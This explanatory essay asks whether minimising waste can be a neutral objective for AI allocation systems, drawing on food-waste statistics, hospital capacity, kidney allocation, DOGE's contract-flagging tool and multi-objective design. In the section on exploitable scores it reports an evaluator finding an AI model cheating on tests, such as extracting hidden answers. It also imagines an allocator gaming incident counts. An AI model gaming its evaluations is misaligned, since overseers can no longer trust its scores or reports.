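A government or an allocating system could minimise waste without taking sides only if it could recognise waste without first deciding what the resources are for. Waste still looks like the most promising of the three targets for anyone who wants a neutral objective, because people who disagree about how much freedom to give up for peace can agree that someone should mend a leaking pipe.

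### Spending without adequate purpose

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024) defines waste as spending government resources "carelessly, extravagantly, or without adequate purpose". Whether spending is extravagant depends on what would have been enough. A $900 chair is extravagant in a waiting room but may be a bargain for a surgeon who sits through ten-hour operations.

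The word "adequate" also matters. GAO leaves it out of the web summary of the same document, which has only "without purpose". The federal inspectors general, who investigate waste inside government departments, use "to no purpose" in their definition, *Waste*. Governments rarely buy something for no purpose. A town that spends $50,000 on fireworks wants its residents to have a good evening, so an auditor looking only for purposeless spending would approve it. To judge whether the purpose was adequate, the auditor would have to decide whether a good evening is worth $50,000.

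GAO can reasonably answer that its auditors don't decide what counts as waste by themselves. They ask whether waste gets in the way of a programme's objectives, which they can take from Congress. Simon recommended the same arrangement, and it works well when the objectives are clear. It also means auditors find waste relative to a goal somebody else has chosen.

### Peel, pigs and second helpings

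Two United Nations bodies measure the food that people don't eat. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) measures *food loss*, which happens between the farm and the shop, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures *food waste* in shops, restaurants and homes. According to UN News' *With 783 million people going hungry* (2024), the world wasted 1.05 billion tonnes of food in 2022, or 19 per cent of what was available to consumers, and FAO estimates losses earlier in the chain at about 13 per cent.

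The Hindu (2024) reports that the 1.05 billion tonnes come to 132 kilograms a person and include inedible parts such as bones and peel. UNEP's *Food Waste Index Report 2024* (2024) explains that FAO's figures for food losses also include the non-edible parts of each commodity. A family that switches from biscuits to fresh mangoes will therefore waste more food by this measure, because it throws away the skins and stones. UNEP's *Food Waste Index 2024 key messages* (2024) suggest that such inedible waste may partly explain why households in hotter countries appear to waste more. UNEP also estimates that households waste at least a billion meals of edible food a day, but calls this figure very conservative.

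The usual international definitions don't count surplus food as waste if it is fed to animals, and none of them counts food that people eat but don't need. Suppose a town brings in 1,000 tonnes of food a year. It bins 190 tonnes, including 60 tonnes of peel, bones and shells, and sends 30 tonnes of stale bread and old vegetables to a pig farm. People eat the other 780 tonnes, which is 80 tonnes more than they need to stay healthy.

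| What counts as waste | Tonnes | Share of the town's food |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the bin | 190 | 19% |
| Edible food in the bin | 130 | 13% |
| Edible food in the bin or fed to pigs | 160 | 16% |
| Edible food in the bin, fed to pigs or eaten beyond need | 240 | 24% |

A council that used the second row could report less waste than one that used the fourth, even if their residents ate the same meals.

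The choice makes an even larger difference when farmers grow crops specifically for animals. Emily Cassidy and colleagues, in *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (2013), estimated that 36 per cent of the calories in the world's crops went to animal feed and that only 12 per cent of those calories came back as meat, milk and eggs. This implies that livestock used up about 32 per cent of all crop calories. Someone who thinks crops are for feeding as many people as possible could call this the biggest waste in the food system, while someone who thinks they are for producing the food people want would say it isn't waste at all.

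Overeating can also be counted as waste. Peter Alexander and colleagues, in *Losses, inefficiencies and waste in the global food system* (2017), defined it as eating more than nutrition requires and found that it contributed at least as much to losses as the food consumers threw away. This finding helps in planning how much land the world needs. But a second slice of birthday cake is a loss only if the purpose of cake is nutrition, and most people eat it for pleasure.

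### An empty bed

Idle capacity is harder still, because something that looks like waste on one day can save a life on another. Suppose a hospital needs eight intensive-care beds on 345 days of the year and fourteen during a 20-day wave of flu. Each bed costs £400,000 a year to staff, even when empty. If the hospital has only eight beds, it will be six short on each of the 20 days, a shortfall of 120 bed-days. With an average stay of five days, 24 patients will go without a bed. Suppose a quarter of them die who would have lived with one.

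| | 8 beds | 14 beds |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of beds in use | 100% | 59% |
| Patients without a bed | 24 | 0 |
| Deaths for lack of a bed | 6 | 0 |
| Yearly cost | £3.2 million | £5.6 million |

The hospital's six extra beds cost £2.4 million a year. Every bed is full during the flu wave, but an auditor who visited in May would find six empty and could easily conclude that the hospital was wasting that money. The extra beds cost £400,000 for each death they prevent, and whether that is too much depends on what else the money could do and how much one is willing to spend to save a life.

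Suppose the wave comes only once every five years. The six beds then cost £12 million for the same six lives, or £2 million per life, and they stand empty four years out of five. People don't normally call a fire insurance premium wasted because the house didn't burn down, but they can buy too much insurance. Two managers who agree on every forecast may still disagree about whether six spare beds are too many.

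Better organisation can sometimes remove the disagreement. If a hospital twenty minutes away has its wave in a different month, the two could share six spare beds instead of keeping six each. That would save £2.4 million a year and still give every patient a bed, provided that patients could be moved safely. An allocating system would be useful if it found such arrangements, but it would choose eight beds if it simply minimised empty ones.

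### Kidneys offered out of turn

In American kidney allocation, the claim that a kidney would otherwise go to waste has allowed officials to bypass the rules about who should get it. When a donor dies, software run by the national transplant network, OPTN, ranks the suitable patients for each kidney. A regional organ procurement organisation then offers it to each patient's hospital in turn. Hospitals often refuse, for example because the donor was old or had high blood pressure. Kidneys deteriorate on ice, so after many refusals the organisation's staff may fear that nobody will take the kidney in time.

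Federal rules allow a hospital to transplant an organ into any medically suitable patient if nobody would otherwise use it, an exception that OPTN (2025) calls the "regulatory wastage provision". Procurement organisations have used similar reasoning to depart from the list and offer an organ to a hospital they expect to accept it, a practice officially called *allocation out of sequence*.

It was once rare. The preprint *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* counts 340 kidneys in 2020, or 2.3 per cent of transplants from deceased donors, and 2,931 in 2023, or 15.8 per cent. In 2024 the number reached 4,595, or 22.6 per cent, according to ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*

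OPTN acknowledges that when staff allocate organs out of sequence, patients lose their chance at an organ to which they were matched. According to a study summarised by the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, people who received kidneys out of sequence were more likely to be older, Hispanic and privately insured, and less likely to have needed dialysis before the transplant. This suggests that the practice tends to pass over younger people, people who rely on public insurance and people already on dialysis.

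The defence is that these patients lost nothing. Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher quoted by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, says the practice often arises when a kidney would otherwise go unused. He also blames well-intentioned rules that send organs all over the country and have left more kidneys unused. If a particular kidney would otherwise go unused, giving it to the sixtieth patient on the list helps her and harms none of the 59 above her.

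Staff can only predict which kidneys would go unused. Suppose they have 100 kidneys that look hard to place. If they follow the waiting list, 70 will reach a patient and 30 will be discarded. If they go straight to hospitals that rarely decline, 95 will reach a patient. The shortcut saves 25 kidneys, but it also gives 70 kidneys to someone other than the people whose turn it was. An allocator that minimised discarded kidneys would take the shortcut every time. An official who also cared about fairness would have to decide how many people may lose their turn for each kidney saved.

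Real staff may be saving fewer than 25. The preprint found no appreciable effect on the share of kidneys used, and the study that Hooper Lundy & Bookman describe reports that the proportion discarded rose by 6.8 per cent between 2020 and 2023. This isn't conclusive, because discards might have risen even faster if staff had followed the list.

Other evidence is harder to explain away. Yu (2026) reports that the median position at which staff left the list fell from 393 to 28. Concluding that nobody wants a kidney is reasonable after 393 refusals but much less so after 28, though an experienced coordinator may sometimes be able to tell by then. In the preprint, 41 per cent of the out-of-sequence kidneys came from donors in the better half of the standard quality index, whose kidneys hospitals would normally be keener to accept.

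In February 2025 the government responded by directing OPTN to tighten its definitions and plan how to make members comply with the wastage provision. Liyanage, Akizhanov and colleagues (2025) note in *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* that the growth of out-of-sequence allocation had by then halted work on new allocation policies of the kind already used for lungs. In August OPTN announced stricter oversight, and The Alliance passed this on to people who work in organ donation in *Staying Compliant with OPTN Allocation Policy* (2025). A month later Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the group responsible for reducing out-of-sequence allocation, reported in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that it had risen from about 1 per cent in 2019 to about 18 per cent in 2024. OPTN's board was still receiving the group's updates in January 2026.

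Dialysis Patient Citizens (2025), a patients' organisation, told the government that it didn't want strict rules to waste kidneys either. But it wanted staff to depart from the waiting list's order only in real emergencies, not because they expected trouble placing a kidney. It feared that these "anticipatory" departures would lead to favouritism and even side payments. If staff must be nearly certain that a kidney would otherwise go unused before they depart from the order, some kidneys will spoil, but under a looser rule more patients will lose their turn. Better predictions would reduce both losses, though somebody would still have to decide how certain staff must be.

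### Contracts marked "munchable"

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the US armed forces. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting group, joined the effort on 17 March and wrote an AI tool for it the next day. The tool used a language model to label each contract "munchable", meaning that VA could cancel it, or not munchable.

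ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces much of Lavingia's instructions to the model. Direct patient care, such as a nurse at the bedside, and necessary consultants whose work VA couldn't do itself were not "munchable". Anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" or that VA's own employees could easily do was munchable. Lavingia also listed as munchable diversity programmes, climate programmes and many "soft services", including case management and the management of healthcare technology. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words.

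The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the model valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices because connectivity was several layers removed from patients. Lavingia had told it to spare audits, but it flagged many of those too. It failed to extract any information about one contract but still labelled it "munchable" because it found no evidence of direct clinical support. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which nurses use to move patients who can't move themselves.

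Some of these mistakes have technical fixes. A better model could read the whole contract, and the correct prices were already in a public database. Lavingia said that he had to use an older model because VA had a contract for it, and that VA staff later corrected the errors.

Even if the model had made no factual mistakes, its judgements of waste would still have depended on what VA was for. Whether a climate programme is waste depends on whether a health department should care about its emissions, and Lavingia assumed in the instructions that it shouldn't. The instructions also treated distance from the patient as a sign of waste, although a nurse needs the lift mechanic's work to turn a heavy patient safely. They called backup administrative staff "munchable" because such staff "create duplicative work", but backup staff are duplicative in the same way as the fourteenth intensive-care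 bed, which is needed when the other thirteen are full.

ProPublica also found that the only corrections to the instructions based on past errors were for cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies how governments use AI, thought the instructions reflected an assumption that contracts were almost inherently wasteful. He pointed out that outside firms can often do jobs such as event planning more cheaply, and that doing them in-house may take staff away from patients. Lavingia accepted that some contracts were worth keeping for this reason, and that VA couldn't hire replacements because of a hiring freeze.

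VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each contract several times before anyone cancelled it. He said that VA would normally end contracts that were wasteful, duplicative or for work it could do itself. Lavingia also said that VA ended no contract without human review, and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output.

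ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the tool's list that VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that the tool was responsible. In early March, before Lavingia arrived, VA had begun cancelling 585 contracts that it called non-essential or duplicative, as Audacy reported.

VA's inspector general later reviewed the whole campaign, as Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports. On one day in February 2025, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, or about 95 an hour. Of the contract actions the inspector general examined, VA ended 535 and later reinstated 100. The 435 that stayed cancelled were worth about $1.1 billion over their full terms, including money VA had already spent. In May 2025, VA had told Congress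 that its cancellations were worth $120.9 billion, a figure that resulted partly from an internal dashboard's miscalculations.

The inspector general also found that contracting officials had generally followed the purchasing rules, and that 86 per cent of the cancelled contract actions were for consulting. VA took the report as confirmation that it had cut hundreds of "wasteful and duplicative" contracts and saved more than $1 billion, with no harm to veterans' care. But the inspector general didn't calculate any savings. Adding up the prices of cancelled contracts shows how much VA had planned to spend on them, but not whether the work was worth the money.

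### Waste on any view

Some waste, however, doesn't depend on anybody's goals. Suppose a clerk forgets to plug in a freezer and 500 doses of vaccine spoil. Doctors wanted the doses for children, and the finance ministry wanted to sell them abroad. They can agree that this was a waste without agreeing on what the doses were for. A defender of the proposal can say that an allocator should prevent losses of this kind and leave the rest to politics.

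A use of resources is *uncontested waste* if some available alternative would serve every affected party's aims at least as well, and at least one party's aims better, after accounting for the time, money and effort needed to find the alternative and switch to it. This applies the Pareto principle to people's aims. It requires a list of the parties and some knowledge of their aims, but no view about which aims are good. People may disagree about who belongs on the list, including whether to count the pigs, which have an interest in what happens to the town's leftovers.

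A judgment about waste has to include the cost of switching, because that cost can be larger than the waste. FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026) describes a GAO review of the Department of Homeland Security, which cut nearly 440 contracts in 2025 and claimed that this would avoid about $10.5 billion in costs. Almost all of the claimed saving came from technology contracts, most of which ran until 2034. But the department still needed the technology, and spent $1.7 billion on it through other contracts within the year. Not all of the $10.5 billion was waste, then, though the department may yet save money overall.

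Real cases often fail the strict condition, because somebody usually gains from waste. If a ministry pays £100 for a £10 hammer, the seller is £90 better off. Farmers who pour milk away to keep the price up gain from doing so. A supermarket that bins its sandwiches at closing time may fear that customers would otherwise wait until then to get them free.

There are two ways to make the condition less strict. The first is for the allocator to compensate the people who lose. If VA pays a firm $100,000 for a report that nobody reads, and the firm would make $15,000 profit on it, VA can cancel the report, pay the firm $15,000 and keep $85,000. This leaves VA better off and nobody worse off, as long as the firm's employees can find other work. The inspector general found that VA had agreed to pay about $10.6 million in 117 completed settlements, while another 150 settlements cost nothing. But a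 firm that settled without payment may still have lost money, and may have settled because it expected a dispute to cost more than it could win.

The other way is to ignore some gains. Most people would ignore the profit of a seller who lied about the price of a hammer, or the few pence that a power company makes when someone leaves the lights on overnight. These exceptions are sensible, but the first depends on a view about what sellers are entitled to, and the second on a view about which losses are too small to matter. The exceptions become much more controversial when an official extends them to the wages of a clerk whose job she thinks unnecessary.

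No one seems to have counted how many official findings of waste would meet the strict condition. The condition probably covers many accidents, such as the spoiled vaccine, and many failures to share information, such as two offices that each pay for the same survey of the same street. These are worth preventing, and software may be good at spotting them. The condition also covers a kidney that everyone on the waiting list would refuse. But staff can be sure of that only after everyone has refused, and by then the kidney may have been on ice too long to use.

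## Writing the objective for an allocating AI system

People agree on what counts as waste in only some decisions, so an allocating system needs instructions for the rest. Suppose a regional government wants software to recommend how to spend its budget for health, policing and supplies. The software forecasts next year's results under three plans that cost the same.

| Plan | Deaths | Conflict incidents | Waste ($ million) |
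|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | **100** | 20 | 50 |
| P2 | 110 | **10** | 30 |
| P3 | 120 | 12 | **5** |

Lower figures are better in every column. One plan *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every target and better on at least one. None of these plans dominates another, so the software can't recommend one without further instructions. Before officials compare deaths with dollars, they also have to make several choices that determine the figures in the table.

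### Whose outcomes count

Suppose all of P1's deaths would be among the region's own residents, but 5 of P2's and 30 of P3's would be in a neighbouring country downstream. If the software counts only residents, the death tolls become 100, 105 and 90, and P3 goes from having the most deaths to the fewest.

The realistic options for whom the objective should count include registered patients, citizens, residents and everyone the plan affects, and officials can add future people or animals to any of these. A hospital has a good reason to put its own patients first, but the case for ignoring people downstream is much weaker when a system controls a river. Gaps in the data can also exclude people without anyone deciding to. A migrant who avoids hospitals and the police may never appear in the records, so the software would give her no weight even if the law required it to count her.

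### How far ahead to look

The software also needs a time horizon and a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from the UK's finance ministry, sets a standard rate of 3.5 per cent. Half a percentage point is for impatience, one point is mainly for the risk of a catastrophe, and two points are included because people will probably be richer in future and will get less from an extra pound. The rate for effects on health and life is 1.5 per cent. It leaves out those two points because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

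Suppose the region can avert either 100 deaths this year or 200 deaths in 30 years' time. At an annual discount rate of 3.5 per cent, the 200 later deaths count as 71, so the region should avert this year's deaths. At 1.5 per cent they count as 128, so it should avert the later ones.

The half percentage point for impatience is the most openly ethical part of the discount rate. HM Treasury cites research that puts plausible values between 0 and 1 per cent. For proposals with effects more than 50 years ahead, officials must repeat the calculation without the allowance for impatience, which raises the present value of £1 million in 100 years' time from about £51,000 to £77,000. The Treasury also says other rates may suit projects that affect people abroad, since growth and the risk of catastrophe differ between countries. The choice of discount rate therefore depends partly on whose outcomes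 count.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommends a rate of 3 per cent for almost all projects, including health. Under its proposals, officials would drop the second calculation and publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people could discuss fairness between generations separately. Analysts would convert health into money before discounting it, and could assume that its value rises by about 2 per cent a year. The 200 later deaths would then count as about 149. If the value of health didn't rise at all, they would count as 82, and the region should act now. The proposal simplifies the discount rate, but much of the disagreement about future lives would become disagreement about the future price of health.

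The horizon matters most for very long projects. Since 2018, British calculations of present value have stopped at 125 years, according to HM Treasury, so a leak from a waste store in year 126 would not affect the total. Freeman and Groom want a separate analysis of welfare for projects that last this long.

### The baseline

If the software only compares totals, it may not need a baseline, because subtracting the same figures from all three plans leaves the differences between them unchanged. But it needs one if officials add a rule such as "no target may get worse". Suppose the region had 115 deaths, 15 conflict incidents and $40 million of waste last year. With those figures as the baseline, only P2 passes, because P1 has more incidents and P3 has more deaths. But if the region expects a bad epidemic and the baseline is its forecast for doing nothing, with 130 deaths, 25 incidents and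 $55 million of waste, all three plans pass.

Decisions about individual patients need a baseline too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) measures the value of giving a patient a bed or a scan against not giving it. The model looks for the allocation with the highest total expected value, given the beds and scans available. The common practice is instead to give resources to patients whose predicted risk is above some threshold. Suppose a monitored bed would cut one patient's risk of getting worse from 90 to 85 per cent and another's from 40 to 10 per cent. If their illnesses are equally severe, a risk threshold favours the first patient and Ferzana's rule favours the second.

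Ferzana tested the rule on a simulated emergency department with 500 patients but only 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. The rule scored 18 to 25 per cent higher than allocation by risk threshold and 45 to 60 per cent higher than random allocation, although the predictions were equally accurate. Its advantage grew as capacity shrank relative to demand, which makes sense because ranking patients matters less when there are beds for most of them.

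But the test scored each rule by almost the same quantity that the winning rule was designed to maximise, less a penalty for leaving severely ill patients without a resource, so the win was unsurprising. The result is a useful reminder that predicting risk accurately doesn't identify who would benefit most, but it can't show that the chosen value is the right one. Ferzana accepts that the highest total may conflict with a fair distribution and recommends adding fairness constraints.

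### When a measure stands in for something else

Each target then needs a measure, and the official counts of deaths, conflict and waste all involve disputed choices. What matters is also often hard to observe, so a system predicts a proxy instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known failure of this kind, in commercial software that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses.

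The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons why sick people might get less care, including poverty, distance from clinics, distrust and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reason, the software treated lower spending as a sign of better health.

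The hospital in the study automatically selected patients whose scores reached the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Replacing healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill would have raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This disparity arose even though the software didn't use race as an input.

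The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model had to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
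| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting cost made some sense, since the programme was partly meant to save money. A region that cared mostly about waste might still prefer the first row, while one that cared mostly about illness would prefer the third. The mistake was to use the first row and describe the result as health need.

Human review made little difference. Doctors considered patients above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. Changing what the score predicted helped much more. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients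 with the same score by 84 per cent.

The US Department of Health and Human Services has since banned discrimination through software used in decisions about patient care, in a rule under the Affordable Care Act called *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (2025), La Cava, Cohen and Aysola explain that providers had to comply by May 2025 and warn that political uncertainty about enforcement makes it hard for hospitals to plan. A court later struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the others in force, according to PRIA's *Court Strips Gender Identity Rules From 2024 Health Nondiscrimination Rule*.

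The rule also requires providers to look for tools that use a protected characteristic as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* argues that this duty should cover every tool, because a tool can be biased whatever its inputs. The 2019 case supports this argument. The software used age and sex, which are protected, so the duty might have covered it, but a version without those inputs would have had the same problem with cost.

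### Scores that a system can exploit

The cost software went wrong without trying to cheat, but a more capable system may find ways to improve its score without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 50% of the time.

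METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimates the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measure of what the model can do.

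These were software tests, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result doesn't show how often an allocating system would cheat. But it is good evidence that a capable system may improve a score in ways officials didn't intend. Suppose the region's software controls where police record incidents. It could reduce the conflict count by sending recording officers to quiet districts. Officials could make this harder by having a separate body collect the figures and check a random sample of cases. They would still have to decide how to score a plan after finding that a person or the software had manipulated part of the evidence for it.

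### Rights as hard limits

Officials may want to rule out some plans however good their totals are. Suppose P1 keeps deaths low partly by locking tuberculosis patients in hospital until they finish their treatment. If the region gives patients an absolute right to leave, P1 is no longer available, and both remaining plans lead to at least ten more deaths than P1. Many people would accept those extra deaths, but they should know about them.

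The alternative is to include a penalty in the objective, such as a cost of $10 million for each violation of a right. The software will then violate the right whenever the predicted gain from doing so exceeds $10 million. This lets the right be traded against other gains, which people who believe in rights usually want to avoid.

An absolute limit on rights violations would leave the software with almost nothing to recommend, because almost any plan carries some risk of violating someone's rights. A police force that makes arrests, for example, will sometimes arrest the wrong person. Officials therefore have to specify how much risk is acceptable. Even a limit of one in 1,000 per person would allow up to 1,000 expected violations in a region of a million people.

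### Adding up the targets

The most common way to combine targets is a weighted sum. For the region, the software could minimise

J = *v*D + *k*C + W,

where D is the number of deaths, C is the number of conflict incidents and W is waste in millions of dollars. The weight *v* is the exchange rate between deaths and waste, or how many million dollars of extra waste the region would accept to prevent one death. The weight *k* does the same for a conflict incident. The lowest score wins.

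| Weights | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = 1, *k* = 1 | 170 | 150 | **137** |
| *v* = 2, *k* = 5 | 350 | **300** | 305 |
| *v* = 5, *k* = 1 | **570** | 590 | 617 |

Any of the three plans can win, although the forecasts are the same in every row. Equal weights treat a death as no worse than $1 million of waste, even though they look the most impartial. If *k* stays at 1, P3 wins when *v* is below 2.3, P2 wins between 2.3 and 3, and P1 wins above 3. So officials can agree on P1 without agreeing on an exact value for a life, as long as they all think it is worth more than $3 million of waste.

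The weights mean nothing without their units. In the bottom row, P1 wins because a death counts as much as $5 million of waste. If a programmer starts recording waste in thousands of dollars and doesn't change the weights, a death counts as much as $5,000 of waste. P1's score becomes 50,520 and P3's becomes 5,612, so P3 wins. Multiplying both weights by 1,000 would restore the original choice. This mistake is easy to make when a database changes its format, and the software wouldn't report an error.

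Some analysts try to avoid the problem by putting every target on a scale from 0 for the best available plan to 1 for the worst and adding the three figures, but the result then depends on which plans are available. With P1, P2 and P3, the lowest total is P2's, at about 1.06, against 1.2 for P3 and 2 for P1. Adding a fourth plan, P4, with 200 deaths, 30 incidents and $60 million of waste, would stretch all three scales and change the winner from P2 to P3, even though nobody would choose P4. It would also change the implied value of a death from $2.25 million of waste to $0.55 million, without anyone having discussed the value of a life.

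A weighted sum can also exclude compromises. A hypothetical plan, P5, has 115 deaths, 11 incidents and $20 million of waste. No other plan dominates it, and a committee that couldn't agree between P2 and P3 might accept it. But its score is always 2.5 higher than the average of P2's and P3's scores, so at least one of them beats it whatever the weights are.

### Priorities, limits and shortlists

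A strict priority order spares the region from setting exchange rates between deaths, conflict and waste, but it still implies an extreme one. If the region puts deaths first, the software picks P1 and uses conflict and waste only to break ties. It would choose P1 even over a plan with 101 deaths and no conflict or waste. If conflict comes first it picks P2, and if waste comes first it picks P3, so the region still has to decide which target comes first.

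Officials could soften the order by treating small differences in deaths, say ten or fewer, as ties and breaking them by waste. P2 then beats P1, because their death tolls are within ten and P2 wastes less. P3 beats P2 for the same reason. But P1 beats P3, because it has 20 fewer deaths. Every plan loses to another, so the software has no best plan to select.

Another method sets limits on all the targets except one. The region could ask for the fewest deaths among plans with at most 12 conflict incidents and $30 million of waste, which gives P2. The limits imply an exchange rate even though nobody has to state one. If the finance minister lowers the waste limit to $25 million, the software switches to P3, which cuts waste by $25 million but has ten more deaths and two more incidents. She may think this is an accounting decision. If she asks for at most nine incidents, no plan qualifies,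 and officials again need a priority order to decide which limit to relax first.

This method has an advantage when people can justify a limit separately. For instance, a hospital might know that it can't safely store more than a certain amount of blood. The method is weaker when officials choose a round number and then treat the result as a technical finding.

The software can also show officials every undominated plan and leave the final choice to them. The officials then set the exchange rates instead of the software, and they can see how many lives would be lost under each plan. They might choose P1 and publish their reasons. This method suits a yearly budget better than a stream of small daily decisions.

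A list of undominated plans still hides some choices, because someone has already decided which outcomes to measure and which plans to consider. The list may also be long, as it was in the example where districts ranked plans at random. With 10,000 plans ranked at random on each of three targets, about 49 would be undominated on average. Officials would probably want the software to shorten the list, and any rule for doing so would need priorities, limits or weights.

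### Sharing places between groups

The same choice arises when a government ranks people instead of plans. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two rules. Under *hierarchical* prioritisation, everyone in the top category gets a place before anyone in the next one. Under *weighted* prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the places. If 200 families and 300 single adults need 100 homes and families rank first, each family has a 50 per cent chance of a home and each single adult has none. If families instead get 70 per cent of the homes and single adults get 30 per cent, each family has a 35 per cent chance and each single adult has a 10 per cent chance.

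Moon and Guha also examine how these rules affect groups that the rules don't mention. They use October 2024 data on people in a large North American city's shelters, where refugees were more likely than others to be in families. When there are homes for only 5 per cent of the shelter population, putting families first gives refugees a 5.5 per cent chance of getting one and everyone else a 4.4 per cent chance, which makes refugees about 26 per cent more likely to get a home. Weights of 70 and 30 per cent reduce this difference to 13 per cent.

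A 26 per cent disparity can look large or small depending on the measure. An official may notice that the two groups' chances differ by only 1.1 percentage points, while a person in the shelter may notice that someone else's chance is a quarter higher. Moon and Guha show that the gap and the ratio can diverge much further when places are scarce. If one group's chance is 40 per cent and another's is 1 per cent, the gap is 39 points and the ratio is 40 to 1. Adding one percentage point to both chances leaves the gap unchanged but cuts the ratio to about 20 to 1.

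Moon and Guha conclude that strict ranking can produce explosive disparities under scarcity. This is true of the ratio, but any ratio becomes large when the smaller figure is close to zero. In the shelter data, the ratio under strict ranking stays flat as long as all the homes go to families. They suggest that homeless people experience the ratio more than the gap, but they didn't ask homeless people about this. Their model also doesn't measure how much each person would gain from a home, so it can't show that fixed shares are better. If families would suffer much more on the street, a 26 per cent disparity may be worth accepting.

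Moon and Guha's version of fixed shares also leaves homes empty once a category has more than it needs. They adopted this rule to keep the model simple. A real city would give the spare homes to someone else, but it would need another rule to decide who gets them.

### Uncertain objectives

The last part of the specification covers uncertainty about facts or values. Suppose P1's 100 deaths are an average, with a 90 per cent chance of 80 deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 280, while P2's 110 deaths are certain. P1 is better on average but worse in the worst case. Better forecasting might narrow the range, but the region also has to decide how much weight to give the worst case.

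Uncertainty about values is harder to reduce. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought AI systems should represent it explicitly. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, he argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes with certainty.

He starts from theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist. In one theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four attractive principles produce a circular ranking. Suppose 1,000 people have excellent lives, all at 100 on a scale of welfare. If they rise to 101 and a million people are added at 1, with lives barely worth living, the first principle implies that the new world isn't worse, since the original people gain and the added lives are worth living. If everyone is then given a welfare of 2,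 the second principle implies that this equal world is at least as good, provided the group at the bottom was large enough. By the third principle, raising everyone to 3 is better still. So a world where every life is barely worth living is better than the original. But by the fourth principle, some world of excellent lives is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living, and the original seems to be such a world.

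A system that ranks all these worlds has to break at least one principle. Training it on human choices doesn't solve this, because the people making them hold the same conflicting principles. Eckersley accepts that philosophers might argue for giving up one of the principles, but thinks it would be irresponsible to build that position into a powerful system while they disagree so much.

He considers two alternatives. The first is a *partial order*, which allows the system to leave the comparison between two outcomes uncertain. At least two of the four comparisons must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the other three would settle it in the wrong direction.

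The second is to give each comparison a probability. Eckersley proves that in a circle of *m* comparisons, at least one must have a probability of 1/*m* or more of being violated. If each of four comparisons had less than a 25 per cent chance of being violated, those chances would add up to less than 100 per cent, leaving some chance that all four held together, which is impossible. The region's circle of P1, P2 and P3 has three comparisons, so at least one must have a probability of a third or more of being violated.

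This is a strong argument against a system that claims to satisfy all four principles, but it doesn't show that every objective leads to a circle. A weighted sum of deaths, conflict and waste ranks the three plans consistently with any positive weights. Eckersley expects similar theorems for other competing goals, such as freedom and knowledge, but his proofs apply only where people's principles form a circle. The region could still have good reason to be uncertain because its citizens disagree about *v* and *k*.

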